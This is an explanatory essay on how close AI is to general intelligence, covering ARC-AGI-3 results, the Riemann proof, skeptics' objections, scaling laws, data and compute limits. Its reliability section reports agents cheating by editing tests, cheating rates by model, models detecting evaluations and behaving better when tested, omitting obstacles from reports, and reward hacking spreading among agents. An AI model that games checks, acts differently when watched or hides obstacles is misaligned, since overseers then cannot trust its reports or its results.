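| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The two setups differ in what the model can remember. In the standard setup, it keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. The Decoder reports that this setup discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the model's low score largely to this loss of reasoning. The adapted setup keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one action to the next and condenses older material when it gets too long.

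ARC Prize prefers the standard setup for comparing companies, and thinks a future AGI should manage with it. But human players remember their reasoning from one move to the next, and the adapted setup adds general memory features without any hints about the games. The 100% score is therefore probably a better measure of what GPT-6.2 Astra can do, while the 70.3% score is fairer for ranking it against its rivals.

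In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize recalls that before the launch it expected even an AI that solved a game to need much more trial and error, and so more actions, than a person. Within six months, GPT-6 Astra had used fewer actions than the typical successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. People were still far cheaper. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 for each game they attempted.

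A high score doesn't prove that a model can adapt to anything new. The ARC Prize Foundation suspects that AI companies trained models, perhaps unintentionally, on huge numbers of puzzles similar to those in the first two tests. In one run, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to colours by the numbers that ARC puzzles use for them, although its instructions didn't mention ARC or give that code. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation made the 110 private games different from the 25 public ones, which makes special preparation harder, but companies could still have trained their models on many invented games in the months after March.

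### Have skeptics moved the goalposts?

Enthusiasts complain that whenever a machine passes a test, skeptics decide the test never mattered. Chess is the standard example. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Hofstadter guessed that any program that could beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, people concluded that chess didn't require general intelligence.

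Skeptics were right that chess was a poor test of general intelligence, since Deep Blue could do nothing else. People may discover that a test is a poor measure of an ability only when a machine passes it in an unexpected way. But a skeptic who treats failure on a test as strong evidence that a machine lacks an ability must also treat success as some evidence that it has the ability.

Suppose a skeptic thinks there is a 20% chance that a certain model can adapt to new problems in general, and also a 20% chance that it will pass a test of adaptation. If a failure would lower the first figure to 15%, a pass must raise it to 40%, because the two results, weighted by how likely they are, have to average out at the original figure:

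0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 40% = 20%

Anyone who cited the scores below 1% in March as evidence that AI couldn't adapt should therefore have changed their mind somewhat by November. How much depends on how the model was trained. If a company trained its model on thousands of similar games, the model might well pass whether or not it can adapt to anything else, so the pass is weaker evidence that it can adapt.

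ARC Prize has a good defence against the charge, because it said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove a system was AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of life. The foundation also calls the gap it measures "a moving target", and intends to replace each test once AI has caught up. That is sensible for researchers looking for weaknesses, but it means there will always be a test that AI fails, so the existence of one is weak evidence of how far away AGI is.

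Companies can also use less demanding definitions of AGI. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as saying that people may look back on GPT-6 Astra as the model with which AGI arrived. That would require a definition of AGI that excludes household chores such as laundry.

Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the ARC-AGI result impressive but no proof of AGI. He also predicted that the model would fail at open-ended tasks in the real world and do best at work whose results can be checked.

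## What do skeptics say today's AI systems still lack?

In 2026, most skeptics say that AI systems lack skill at tasks whose results a computer can't check, an understanding of the physical world, the ability to learn on the job, and reliability. Over the past year AI has improved a great deal at office work that is hard to check, which weakens the first objection. AI still handles objects far worse than people do. It also can't learn a job over months the way a new employee does, and even the most careful models sometimes cheat.

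### Why checkable answers matter

Reasoning models owe much of their skill to reinforcement learning. In a common version, the model attempts the same problem several times and a program marks each attempt. Training then makes the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely, in proportion to

A = r − r̄

Here r is the attempt's reward and r̄ is the average reward across all attempts at that problem. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and two of eight attempts are right. The average is 0.25, so A is +0.75 for each right attempt and −0.25 for each wrong one. If all eight are wrong, every A is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

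The model does not need human solutions to copy, so it can practise on millions of problems and find methods that nobody showed it. But its attempts must be graded correctly nearly every time. Proofs and computer programs can be graded this reliably. For a business plan, a company has to pay people to rate the attempts or train a second model to predict their ratings, and the model being trained will learn to exploit any mistakes in the ratings.

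Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used one large model in place of a human judge, trained smaller models to imitate its ratings, and then trained a language model to get high ratings from the smaller models. The smaller models' ratings kept rising, but the large model's ratings rose for a while and then fell.

Skeptics therefore expect AI to improve quickly in mathematics and programming and much more slowly elsewhere. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus add in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that success on individual tasks, including open problems in mathematics, is not enough to establish general intelligence, which requires flexible competence in unfamiliar situations. This is a fair answer to people who say AGI is already here. The three also call AI's outputs statistical approximations of intelligence,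 but that objection, like Searle's, doesn't imply any limit on which tasks a machine can do.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859, concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Aaronson (2026) explains it in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* as the claim that the number of primes up to n is very close to what it would be if each whole number x had a probability of 1/ln x of being prime, with an error never much larger than the square root of n. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that a standard formula gives that count to within about 1.1 million.

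Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis on 20 November 2026 that he had found with the company's model Claude. It was 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for proofs. A small program called the kernel checks every step. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day, after dozens of people had compiled the code, two separate tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several independent checkers had accepted the steps.

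Almost nobody expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis so soon. In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala used it as their example of a problem whose solution date nobody could predict. A few days before the proof, the central estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus was 2035, according to *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026), and in October the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050. In August, Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) had described AI models as nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians. In September 2024, Gary Marcus accused an OpenAI employee of misleading the public by suggesting that AI might solve the problem.

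Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but denies that it means AGI has arrived. He first objects that Claude needed extensive guidance from an exceptional mathematician. Alpöge's statement, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* summarizes it, partly supports this. Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar result in a simpler setting. One of Stepanov's techniques doesn't work for whole numbers, so Alpöge replaced it with a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. But near the end, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced me", and he admits he is not yet expert in the parts it contributed.

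Other results needed much less expert help. An August paper on the Riemann zeta function lists Claude (2026) as its author and credits Jarred Sumner, a programmer, with posing the problem and guiding the investigation. Anthropic describes the result as a by-product of asking Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which it couldn't do at the time. In October, OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems, mostly with a single prompt each, and reported solutions or progress on 372 of them. AI can now do a good deal of original mathematics with little guidance, though it failed on about nine in ten of OpenAI's problems and worked on the most famous problem with an expert partner, as human mathematicians often do.

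Marcus also objects that the proof relied on Lean and on Mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of mathematics that hundreds or thousands of people built over years. Medicine and business have nothing like it. This is his best argument, because it gives a reason why success in mathematics might not extend to other fields. He is slightly wrong to call Lean a solving system. Lean has some tools that fill in routine steps, but it mainly checks proofs, and a person or another system still has to come up with the ideas.

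By the day of Alpöge's announcement, Aaronson knew of no AI result with a Lean certificate that had to be retracted, while several results without one had been wrong. OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 October manuscripts within a day because of a sign error.

Marcus compares the achievement to Deep Blue's chess victory, which he regards as a feat of brute force that led to little else. The comparison doesn't fit the machine well, because Claude is a general-purpose model that also writes software and produces designs for clients. But Marcus may turn out to be right that this particular feat won't lead to much.

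Many mathematicians are unhappy that the proof teaches them so little, and their complaint supports the skeptics. Tao said that "we've learned almost nothing mathematically" from it, according to The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*, and compared the method to strip-mining. Alpöge tried to produce a readable version with AI and got more than 250,000 pages. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* quotes him as calling the result an "unreadable travesty of slop". AI had produced a proof that a computer could check, but it failed to make that proof readable, which only a reader can judge. This failure may not last long, since a version with 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length, was online by 25 November.

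Häggström, a mathematician who fears an intelligence explosion, replies that mathematical ability has much in common with the ability to do AI research. If he is right, AI could speed up its own development without being good at everything. Some of that research is easy to check, such as whether a change makes a program run faster. It is harder to check whether the right experiment was chosen for a month of computing time.

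### Work that is harder to check

Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that AI will solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding. Two measurements from outside mathematics suggest that this gap, though real, is closing.

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system. The system and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests before making a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for the physicians, who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system was right 80% of the time and the physicians 47%.

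No program can prove that a diagnosis is correct, so this is some evidence of skill beyond formal checking. But the test was fairly favorable to AI systems. Every case had a known answer, so developers could train a system on similar cases. The information also came as text, whereas a doctor on a ward has to notice that a patient looks grey or is lying about how much he drinks.

The work in the Remote Labor Index is harder for a computer to grade. For *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues collected 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video animation, game development and data analysis. The typical project had taken a professional more than ten hours. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files, and people then judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's.

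The best agent managed 2.5% of the projects in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

A sixteenfold rise in thirteen months is hard to reconcile with the idea that reinforcement learning helps only where a program can mark the answer. Skills from checkable work may carry over, since an architect's model also has to open without errors and match the measurements in the brief. Companies may also have become better at training models on human judgements. The published scores aren't enough to tell these explanations apart. The difference matters because skills that carry over would reach new fields without extra training there, while training on human judgements has to be repeated for each field.

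Even the best model fell short on most of the projects. The index also leaves out work that depends on talking to clients or colleagues, which is a large part of most office jobs.

### Learning about the physical world

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks language models are the wrong approach to human-level AI. He left Meta, where he had been chief AI scientist, and founded a company to build what he calls world models. A world model predicts what will happen next in a physical scene, including what will happen if the system takes a particular action.

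His argument starts from how much children learn by looking. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second, the child has taken in roughly 10^14 bytes, about as much as all the text used to train a large language model. People don't bother to write down most of what the child learns this way, such as how a cup tips over.

Bytes are a poor measure of learning, though, because most of what reaches the eye in one second is the same as in the second before. Children born blind take in far less data and still learn to reason normally, so a large amount of visual data can't be essential to intelligence. But these children do touch and handle things, which a language model can't.

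Predicting video is also harder than predicting text. A language model assigns a probability to each word it might write next. A video has far too many possible next frames to list, and a system trained to minimize its error on every pixel produces a blur. For instance, if a ball on a ridge could roll left or right, the prediction with the lowest average error shows a faint ball on each side.

LeCun's solution, set out in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), is to predict a summary of the next frame instead of the frame. During training the system minimizes

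|P(s, a) − s′|²

where s summarizes what the system sees now, a is an action, s′ summarizes what it sees afterwards, and P is the predictor. The summary can ignore details that nobody could predict, such as the movement of each leaf on a tree. (The system could cheat by giving every scene the same summary, which would make the error zero, so training has to include something that prevents this.) To plan, the system imagines several series of actions and picks the one whose predicted result is closest to its goal.

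Meta tested the idea in *V-JEPA 2* (2025). Researchers trained a model on more than a million hours of video and then on just 62 hours of recordings from robot arms. Robot arms controlled by the model could pick up unfamiliar objects in a new room and put them down elsewhere in 65% to 80% of attempts. The result is impressive for so little robot data, but moving a cup across a table is much simpler than housework. It also doesn't show that language models can't develop such abilities another way.

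Two days after the Riemann proof, LeCun mocked Elon Musk's claim that superintelligence had arrived. NDTV (2026) quotes him as saying that "we still don't have level-5 autonomous driving", although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours. He also said that no robot comes close to what an 8-year-old can do without training. One reply was that the 17-year-old has had 17 years of training, and another was that driverless cars already carry paying passengers.

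Driverless cars provide evidence for both sides. A level-5 car could drive anywhere a person can. Driverless taxis are at level 4, which means they drive themselves only in certain areas and conditions. Waymo, the largest American operator, said in February 2026 that it was giving more than 400,000 rides a week in six metropolitan areas. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for Waymo, compared 56.7 million miles of its driving with human crash rates in the same cities and found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries.

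So machines can drive better than people in the places their developers have prepared. LeCun's example does show how much practice they need. A learner covers perhaps 600 miles in 20 hours. Waymo's cars have driven many thousands of times as far, with detailed maps and remote staff who can advise them when they get stuck.

The laundry left unwashed in November's humanoid test suggests that home robots are much further behind. Developers can train language models on what people publish online, but they have no comparable data for robots because people don't record the forces their fingers apply. This is a serious obstacle to AGI if the definition includes physical work, but it matters little if the definition covers only office work, as the one the Forecasting Research Institute gave its panel does.

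### Learning on the job

A language model's knowledge and skills are stored in its weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that determine how it responds to a text. Training adjusts the weights, and afterwards the company freezes them and gives every customer the same model. A conversation changes only the text the model reads, so the model retains nothing from it once that text is gone.

In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used an analogy to explain why it matters that AI can't learn on the job as easily as a person does. He imagined teaching the saxophone by letting a student try once, sending her away at the first mistake, and writing instructions for the next student, who has never played either. No set of instructions would be good enough. Patel is a weak skeptic because he gave a date for the missing ability, guessing that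 by about 2032 AI would learn an office job as easily as a person does.

METR has measured how much such learning can speed up work. In the study that introduced time horizons, outside programmers took 5 to 18 times as long as a piece of software's maintainers to fix the same problems. METR generally bases its human times on people who are new to the task. If the same ratio held for other work, a task that takes a newcomer a 40-hour week would take an experienced employee between two and eight hours. Models that can do "a week of work" may therefore replace much less than a week of an experienced employee's time.

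The obvious remedy is to keep adjusting the weights while the model works. The main difficulty is that learning something new can erase what the model learned before. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen found this in 1989, when they taught a small neural network to add one to other numbers and then to add two. As it learned the new sums, it lost the old ones. Every weight affects many skills, so a change that improves one can damage others. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and continual learning means learning new things one after another without it.

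Developers can reduce the damage by changing less. In low-rank adaptation, they freeze a table of weights W and train a small correction to it:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, it contains 100 million numbers. B could have 10,000 rows and 16 columns, and A 16 rows and 10,000 columns, leaving 320,000 numbers to train, or 0.3% as many. A company could afford to store a correction that small for each customer. But *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman et al., 2024) found that models trained this way kept more of their old abilities but learned less of the new material than models with all their weights retrained.

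An employee also learns from a handful of experiences and has some sense of which ones to remember. A model that updated itself would have to do both without a teacher, and it could learn a customer's mistakes or be deliberately corrupted. The updated model would also differ from the one its developer had tested.

For now, companies mostly work around the problem by letting agents write notes to themselves, search old files, and take in very long documents at once. This works better than Patel's story suggests. GPT-6 Astra figured out the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 without any change to its weights, and did much better when it could keep its earlier reasoning. But those games are short and have clear rules. Notes help less with things people know but can't easily put into words, such as which of a boss's instructions to take literally.

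Retraining is another substitute, since developers release new models every few months and can train them on what earlier ones did. A lesson from one workplace could then reach every copy of the new model, while no human employee can pass on lessons that widely. The limits are partly legal, because many business customers don't allow developers to train on their data.

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, thinks the Riemann proof marks the arrival of superintelligence. In Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*, he says "lack of raw intelligence was not the bottleneck" in other fields, where models needed domain knowledge, context and know-how. He presents these as minor constraints, but they are what people learn on the job, so his view of today's systems is closer to Patel's than it sounds.

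### Reliability

LeCun has argued that small errors ruin long answers. If each step has a chance e of going wrong and the steps are independent, the chance of getting through n steps without an error is

(1 − e)^n

A system with a 1% error rate per step has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error. The weakness of the argument is the assumption that every error is fatal. If the system notices and repairs nine errors out of ten, the effective error rate falls to 0.1% and the chance of success rises to 90%. Reasoning models do correct their own errors, which is one reason they can finish tasks with thousands of steps.

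The philosopher Toby Ord applied the same idea to METR's data in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). If the risk of a fatal error is the same in every minute of a task, the chance of success is 2^(−t/h), where t is the task's length and h is the 50% time horizon. With the 16-hour horizon METR measured for Claude Mythos Preview, a model would succeed at 80% of five-hour tasks and 99% of 14-minute tasks.

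METR's actual figure for 80% was just over three hours, so the model's success rate fell faster than this. Extending METR's logistic curve through the two measured points gives only about 4 minutes at 99%. Both numbers are well outside what METR tested, and people fail at long tasks too. Still, the model can do much longer tasks half the time than it can do almost every time, which explains how the same system can seem brilliant to one user and useless to another.

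Quick checks close much of this gap. A programmer can run an agent ten times and keep the attempt that passes the tests. No language model writes 17 million lines without errors, but the Riemann proof is that long and Lean's checkers accepted all of it. A tax return or legal brief has to be checked by a person reading all of it, which can take nearly as long as preparing it did.

Some failures are harder to forgive than mistakes, because the agent makes bad work look good. Agents trained to pass a check can learn to satisfy it without doing the task, for instance by editing the test. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which records how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios:

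| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The spread suggests that cheating depends a lot on how a company trains its models. Even low rates add up over repeated runs: an agent that cheats in 4.1% of runs has a 57% chance of cheating at least once in 20, and at 0.8% the chance is 15%. These rates come from safety tests, so agents may cheat more or less often in ordinary work.

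The true rates could also be higher than the measured ones. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of detecting when it was being evaluated, and a model that detects a test may behave better during it. In two of OpenAI's tests, the new model more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work, such as a missing file.

Agents may cheat more in teams. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) took agents that rarely cheated alone and let them see a teammate's cheat accepted. After that, 94% of them cheated too. A company that tests agents one at a time would miss this effect.

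Of the skeptics' objections, unreliability best matches what users of AI complain about. But it is the weakest basis for a claim about the coming decades, because error rates have been falling and nobody has identified a limit to how far they can fall.

### Will scaling up current methods be enough?

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a report on the future of AI research that included a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. Of the respondents, 76% said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

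Marcus has said the same for years. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reports his view that the scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its data and computing power, are only observed regularities, like Moore's law, and have already begun to fade. In the same article, OpenAI's Greg Brockman estimates that the field is 70% to 80% of the way to AGI. He expects AGI within a couple of years and thinks it will be able to do almost any intellectual task on a computer, though its abilities will still be uneven.

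The AAAI figure reflects opinion from a time when the best agents could do hardly any of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. More recent surveys ask different questions. The 2050 median from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel suggests that many specialists still see large gaps. In August 2026 Anthropic asked its own staff and a sample of American adults whether AI would be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Among the staff who answered, 91% said yes, compared with 39% of the public sample. These staff know more about the company's models than most people do, but also have more reason to be hopeful.

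The AAAI question does not define what counts as a current approach. When the survey appeared, reasoning models were about six months old, and much of the progress since then has come from training them on longer tasks and giving them tools and memory. Someone who answered "unlikely" in 2025 because they thought AI needed new methods could be right and still see AGI arrive early if those methods are found quickly.

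## Could AI development run short of data, computing power, energy or money?

As of December 2026, no shortage of data, computing power, energy or money has stopped AI development, though memory chips are scarce and two of the largest investors are spending more cash than their businesses bring in. AI companies will probably have used most of the useful public text by about 2028, but they have partial substitutes for it. Growth in computing power will probably slow around the end of the decade, mainly because spending can't keep rising by 80% a year. That would delay AGI by months to decades, depending on how far improved methods can make up for the slowdown.

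### Why each improvement costs more than the last

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, that relates a language model's errors to the resources used in training it. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known one in 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's average error when it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). N is the number of weights in the model, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. E is the error that no model could remove, because text is partly unpredictable. A and B are constants, α is about 0.34, and β is about 0.28.

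Suppose a company multiplies both N and D by ten. The second term falls to 46% of its old value and the third to 52%, so the removable error roughly halves. But training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so the company needs 100 times as much computing power. Halving the removable error again requires another 100-fold increase, or 10,000-fold in all. If computing power grows fourfold every year, each halving takes a little over three years.

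The formula predicts errors on text, and nobody has a reliable way to infer a model's abilities from those errors. It is also only an observed regularity, as Marcus says. Still, Sarma and colleagues count scaling laws, trends in computing power and investment among the few inputs to AGI forecasts that have predictive value.

### When will the text run out?

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated how much public human text exists and how quickly AI companies are using it. In 2024 they updated their figures, estimating that the web pages indexed by search engines contain about 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Only 10% to 40% of that is good enough for training, but models can keep learning from the same text over several passes, which multiplies the effective supply by three to five. For instance, keeping a quarter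 of the text and using it three times gives nearly 400 trillion tokens, which is close to their central estimate.

The largest known training set in 2024 had 15 trillion tokens, and training sets had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate they would reach 400 trillion in under four years. Villalobos and colleagues estimated a median date of 2028 for this, with a range from 2026 to 2032. It would happen about a year earlier if companies trained their models on much more text than is optimal under the scaling law. Many do, because a smaller model with more training is cheaper to run.

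The leading companies rarely publish the size of their training sets, so it is hard to check how close the limit is now. Epoch AI lists Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. By the usual rule of 20 tokens per weight, a run that size would use about 41 trillion tokens, or a tenth of the supply. Grok 4 probably used fewer, because some of its computing power went into reinforcement learning. This is roughly consistent with reaching the limit in 2028 or a little later.

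Companies have only poor options for getting more human text. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that using private messages and closed social media would delay the limit by only about a year and a half, and it would seriously violate people's privacy. They also calculate that ten million people typing for eight hours a day could write 70 trillion words a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Four technology companies now spend more than that on equipment each year, but the text would still be expensive, and people would write it only for the pay.

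Text generated by AI is more promising, at least where a computer can check it and the company can keep only what passes. Reinforcement learning doesn't need human solutions either, so reasoning models have improved since 2024 without a matching increase in human text. But both methods require additional computing power. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, published in 2024, estimates that generating a full set of high-quality training text would take about as much computing power as the training itself. A company that runs out of text could therefore make up the shortage by spending about twice as much on computing power.

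The post *Slowdown After 2028* also raises the possibility that reasoning training mostly draws out abilities a model has already learned from text. If so, a shortage of text would eventually hold back reasoning too. The Riemann proof is some evidence against this, since no text contained it, but a new proof can still combine skills that were all in the text.

### Can AI learn from its own output?

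Repeated training on AI text can make models worse. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, trace this "model collapse" to three kinds of error that build up as each model learns from the one before:

1. A training set is finite, so rare things may be missing from it.
2. A model may be too simple for the data, as when a single bell curve has to describe data with two peaks.
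3. The training procedure may fail to find the best version of the model, even with unlimited data.

The first error alone is enough to cause collapse. Suppose one text in 1,000 mentions a rare disease, and a model writes 1,000 texts to train its successor. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the disease, in which case neither the successor nor any later model learns about it.

The same thing happens to the spread of a set of numbers. Suppose a model learns a bell curve with a variance of 100 by drawing ten samples and calculating their average and variance. The next model learns from ten samples of the new curve, and so on. Ten samples lie slightly closer to their own average than to the true one, so on average their variance is only nine-tenths of the true variance. These are the average results:

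| Generation | Variance |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 90 |
| 5 | 59 |
| 10 | 35 |
| 20 | 12 |
| 50 | 0.5 |

Statisticians have a standard correction for this bias, but it doesn't prevent the collapse. If the variance rises by half in one generation and falls by half in the next, it ends at 75% of its original value, and enough of these changes take it towards zero. Shumailov and colleagues proved that this happens with probability 1 if each generation has the same number of samples.

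Model collapse can take a very long time, however. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) finds that the spread disappears after roughly as many generations as there are samples in each. A model also forgets a word after a time roughly proportional to how often the word occurred in the original text, so the risk is mainly to rare knowledge.

Shumailov and colleagues also tested a small language model. They trained it on Wikipedia articles, had it generate a new training set of the same size, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. By the fifth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced text about something translated into more than 100 languages. When they kept a random 10% of the original data in every round, the models got only slightly worse.

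Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argue that the worst results come from the unrealistic assumption that each generation's text replaces everything before it. In practice, old text stays available. They trained series of small language models on short stories and found that errors grew with every generation when each new set of stories replaced the last, but stayed level or fell when they added the new stories to the old ones.

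They also explain this with a simple mathematical model. If new data replace the old, every generation adds the same amount of error, so ten generations add ten times as much as one. If the data accumulate, the tenth generation's output is only a tenth of the training set, and the error it adds shrinks with the square of that share. The total is then at most

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

times the first generation's error, a sum that never exceeds 1.65 however many terms it has.

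This is a good answer to the claim that AI text on the web will ruin future models, but it needs some qualifications. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that models of human faces still got slowly worse with accumulated data, losing details such as glasses. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "original" stories in their language experiment. A later result in *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) holds only if real data remain more than a negligible share of the total, and that share keeps shrinking if synthetic data pile up.

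Keeping the old data prevents collapse, but a model can still stop improving if the synthetic text adds nothing to what it learned from the human text. Checking the output with a proof checker or a real experiment adds information, which is why substitutes for human text work best in mathematics and programming.

### Computing power and electricity

Epoch AI's 2024 analysis asked how large a training run could be by 2030 if training computation kept growing fourfold a year. On that trend, the largest run would take about 2 × 10^29 operations, or 10,000 times as many as GPT-4. Epoch AI estimated the largest run that each of four limits would allow:

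| Limit | Supply available to one developer by 2030 | Largest run, compared with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 1,000 to 100,000 times |
| Chips | 20 million to 400 million H100s or the equivalent | 5,000 to 250,000 times |
| Data, including images and video | 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens | 3,000 to 10 million times |
| Delays within the run | – | 150,000 to 5 million times |

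The H100 was Nvidia's leading AI chip at the time. The trend's 10,000-fold increase falls within the first three ranges and below the fourth, so Epoch AI judged it feasible but not guaranteed. Electricity seemed likely to run short first, then chips.

Epoch AI's electricity estimate starts from a model that Meta trained in 2024 using 27 megawatts. If the trend continued, a training run in 2030 would use 5,000 times as much computation. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, arithmetic to use half as much energy, and training to be spread over three times as long. The run would then need about 200 times as much power, or nearly 6 gigawatts. All US data centres together used about 20 gigawatts on average in 2024.

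Time is a bigger problem than money in supplying power for AI. Epoch AI expected the power supply for a training run to cost only about 40% as much as the chips. Gas and solar plants take less than two years to build, but a new transmission line takes about ten, and power plants were waiting an average of five years to connect to the American grid.

Delays during training are a more unusual limit. A model's layers must run one after another, and thousands of chips have to exchange results at each layer. The model also has to finish one batch of text before it starts the next. Larger batches help up to a point, beyond which the extra text teaches the model very little. A training run therefore has a minimum duration even with unlimited chips, but this won't limit AI development until well after 2030.

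So far, growth has kept to the trend. Grok 4 used about 25 times as much computation as GPT-4, which came out 28 months earlier, and growth of fourfold a year would give the same factor. Epoch AI reports that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. An Amazon site that Anthropic uses, which held the record for a time, has about 1.1 gigawatts of power and cost $35 billion. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports a projection that the leading system of June 2030 will need 9 gigawatts and cost $200 billion.

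The supply of chips is growing more slowly than the computing power used in training runs has grown. Epoch AI finds that the computing power added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. For now, the leading developers can grow faster than the total by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Starting from a quarter, their share can grow at most fourfold. If training grows fourfold a year and supply 2.5-fold, they would reach that limit in about three years.

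Companies use the same chips to train new models and to serve customers. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to run a given model grows 3.4-fold a year, while demand for AI output grows roughly tenfold. The demand figure is very rough, because it mixes output from large and small models. A shortage would first raise prices and push ordinary users onto smaller models. It would slow the development of new abilities only if companies moved chips from training to serving customers.

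### The memory shortage

AI chips need large amounts of fast memory, and in 2024 Epoch AI named the production of this memory as one of two main obstacles to making more chips. Manufacturers raised output partly by converting capacity that had been used for ordinary memory. Alderson notes in *Is the AI compute crunch here?* that the price of one common type of memory module rose from $110 to $415 between May and December 2025.

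The memory shortage continued through 2026. Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026) gives estimates by the market researcher IDC, which says supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take about half of available memory capacity. IDC expects the average smartphone to cost about 29% more in 2026, and phone and PC shipments each to fall by about 14%.

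AI companies have so far dealt with the shortage by outbidding phone makers, so most of the lost production has been in other industries. This can't continue indefinitely, because AI companies already take half of the supply and can at most double their share. After that, growth depends on new factories, which Alderson expects in large numbers from 2028.

### Will investors keep paying?

Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (2026) reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together plan to spend up to $740 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026. They spent about $410 billion in 2025. The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026) cites Bloomberg's count of more than $3 trillion in future commitments by the same four companies and Oracle. That total includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated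 to AI.

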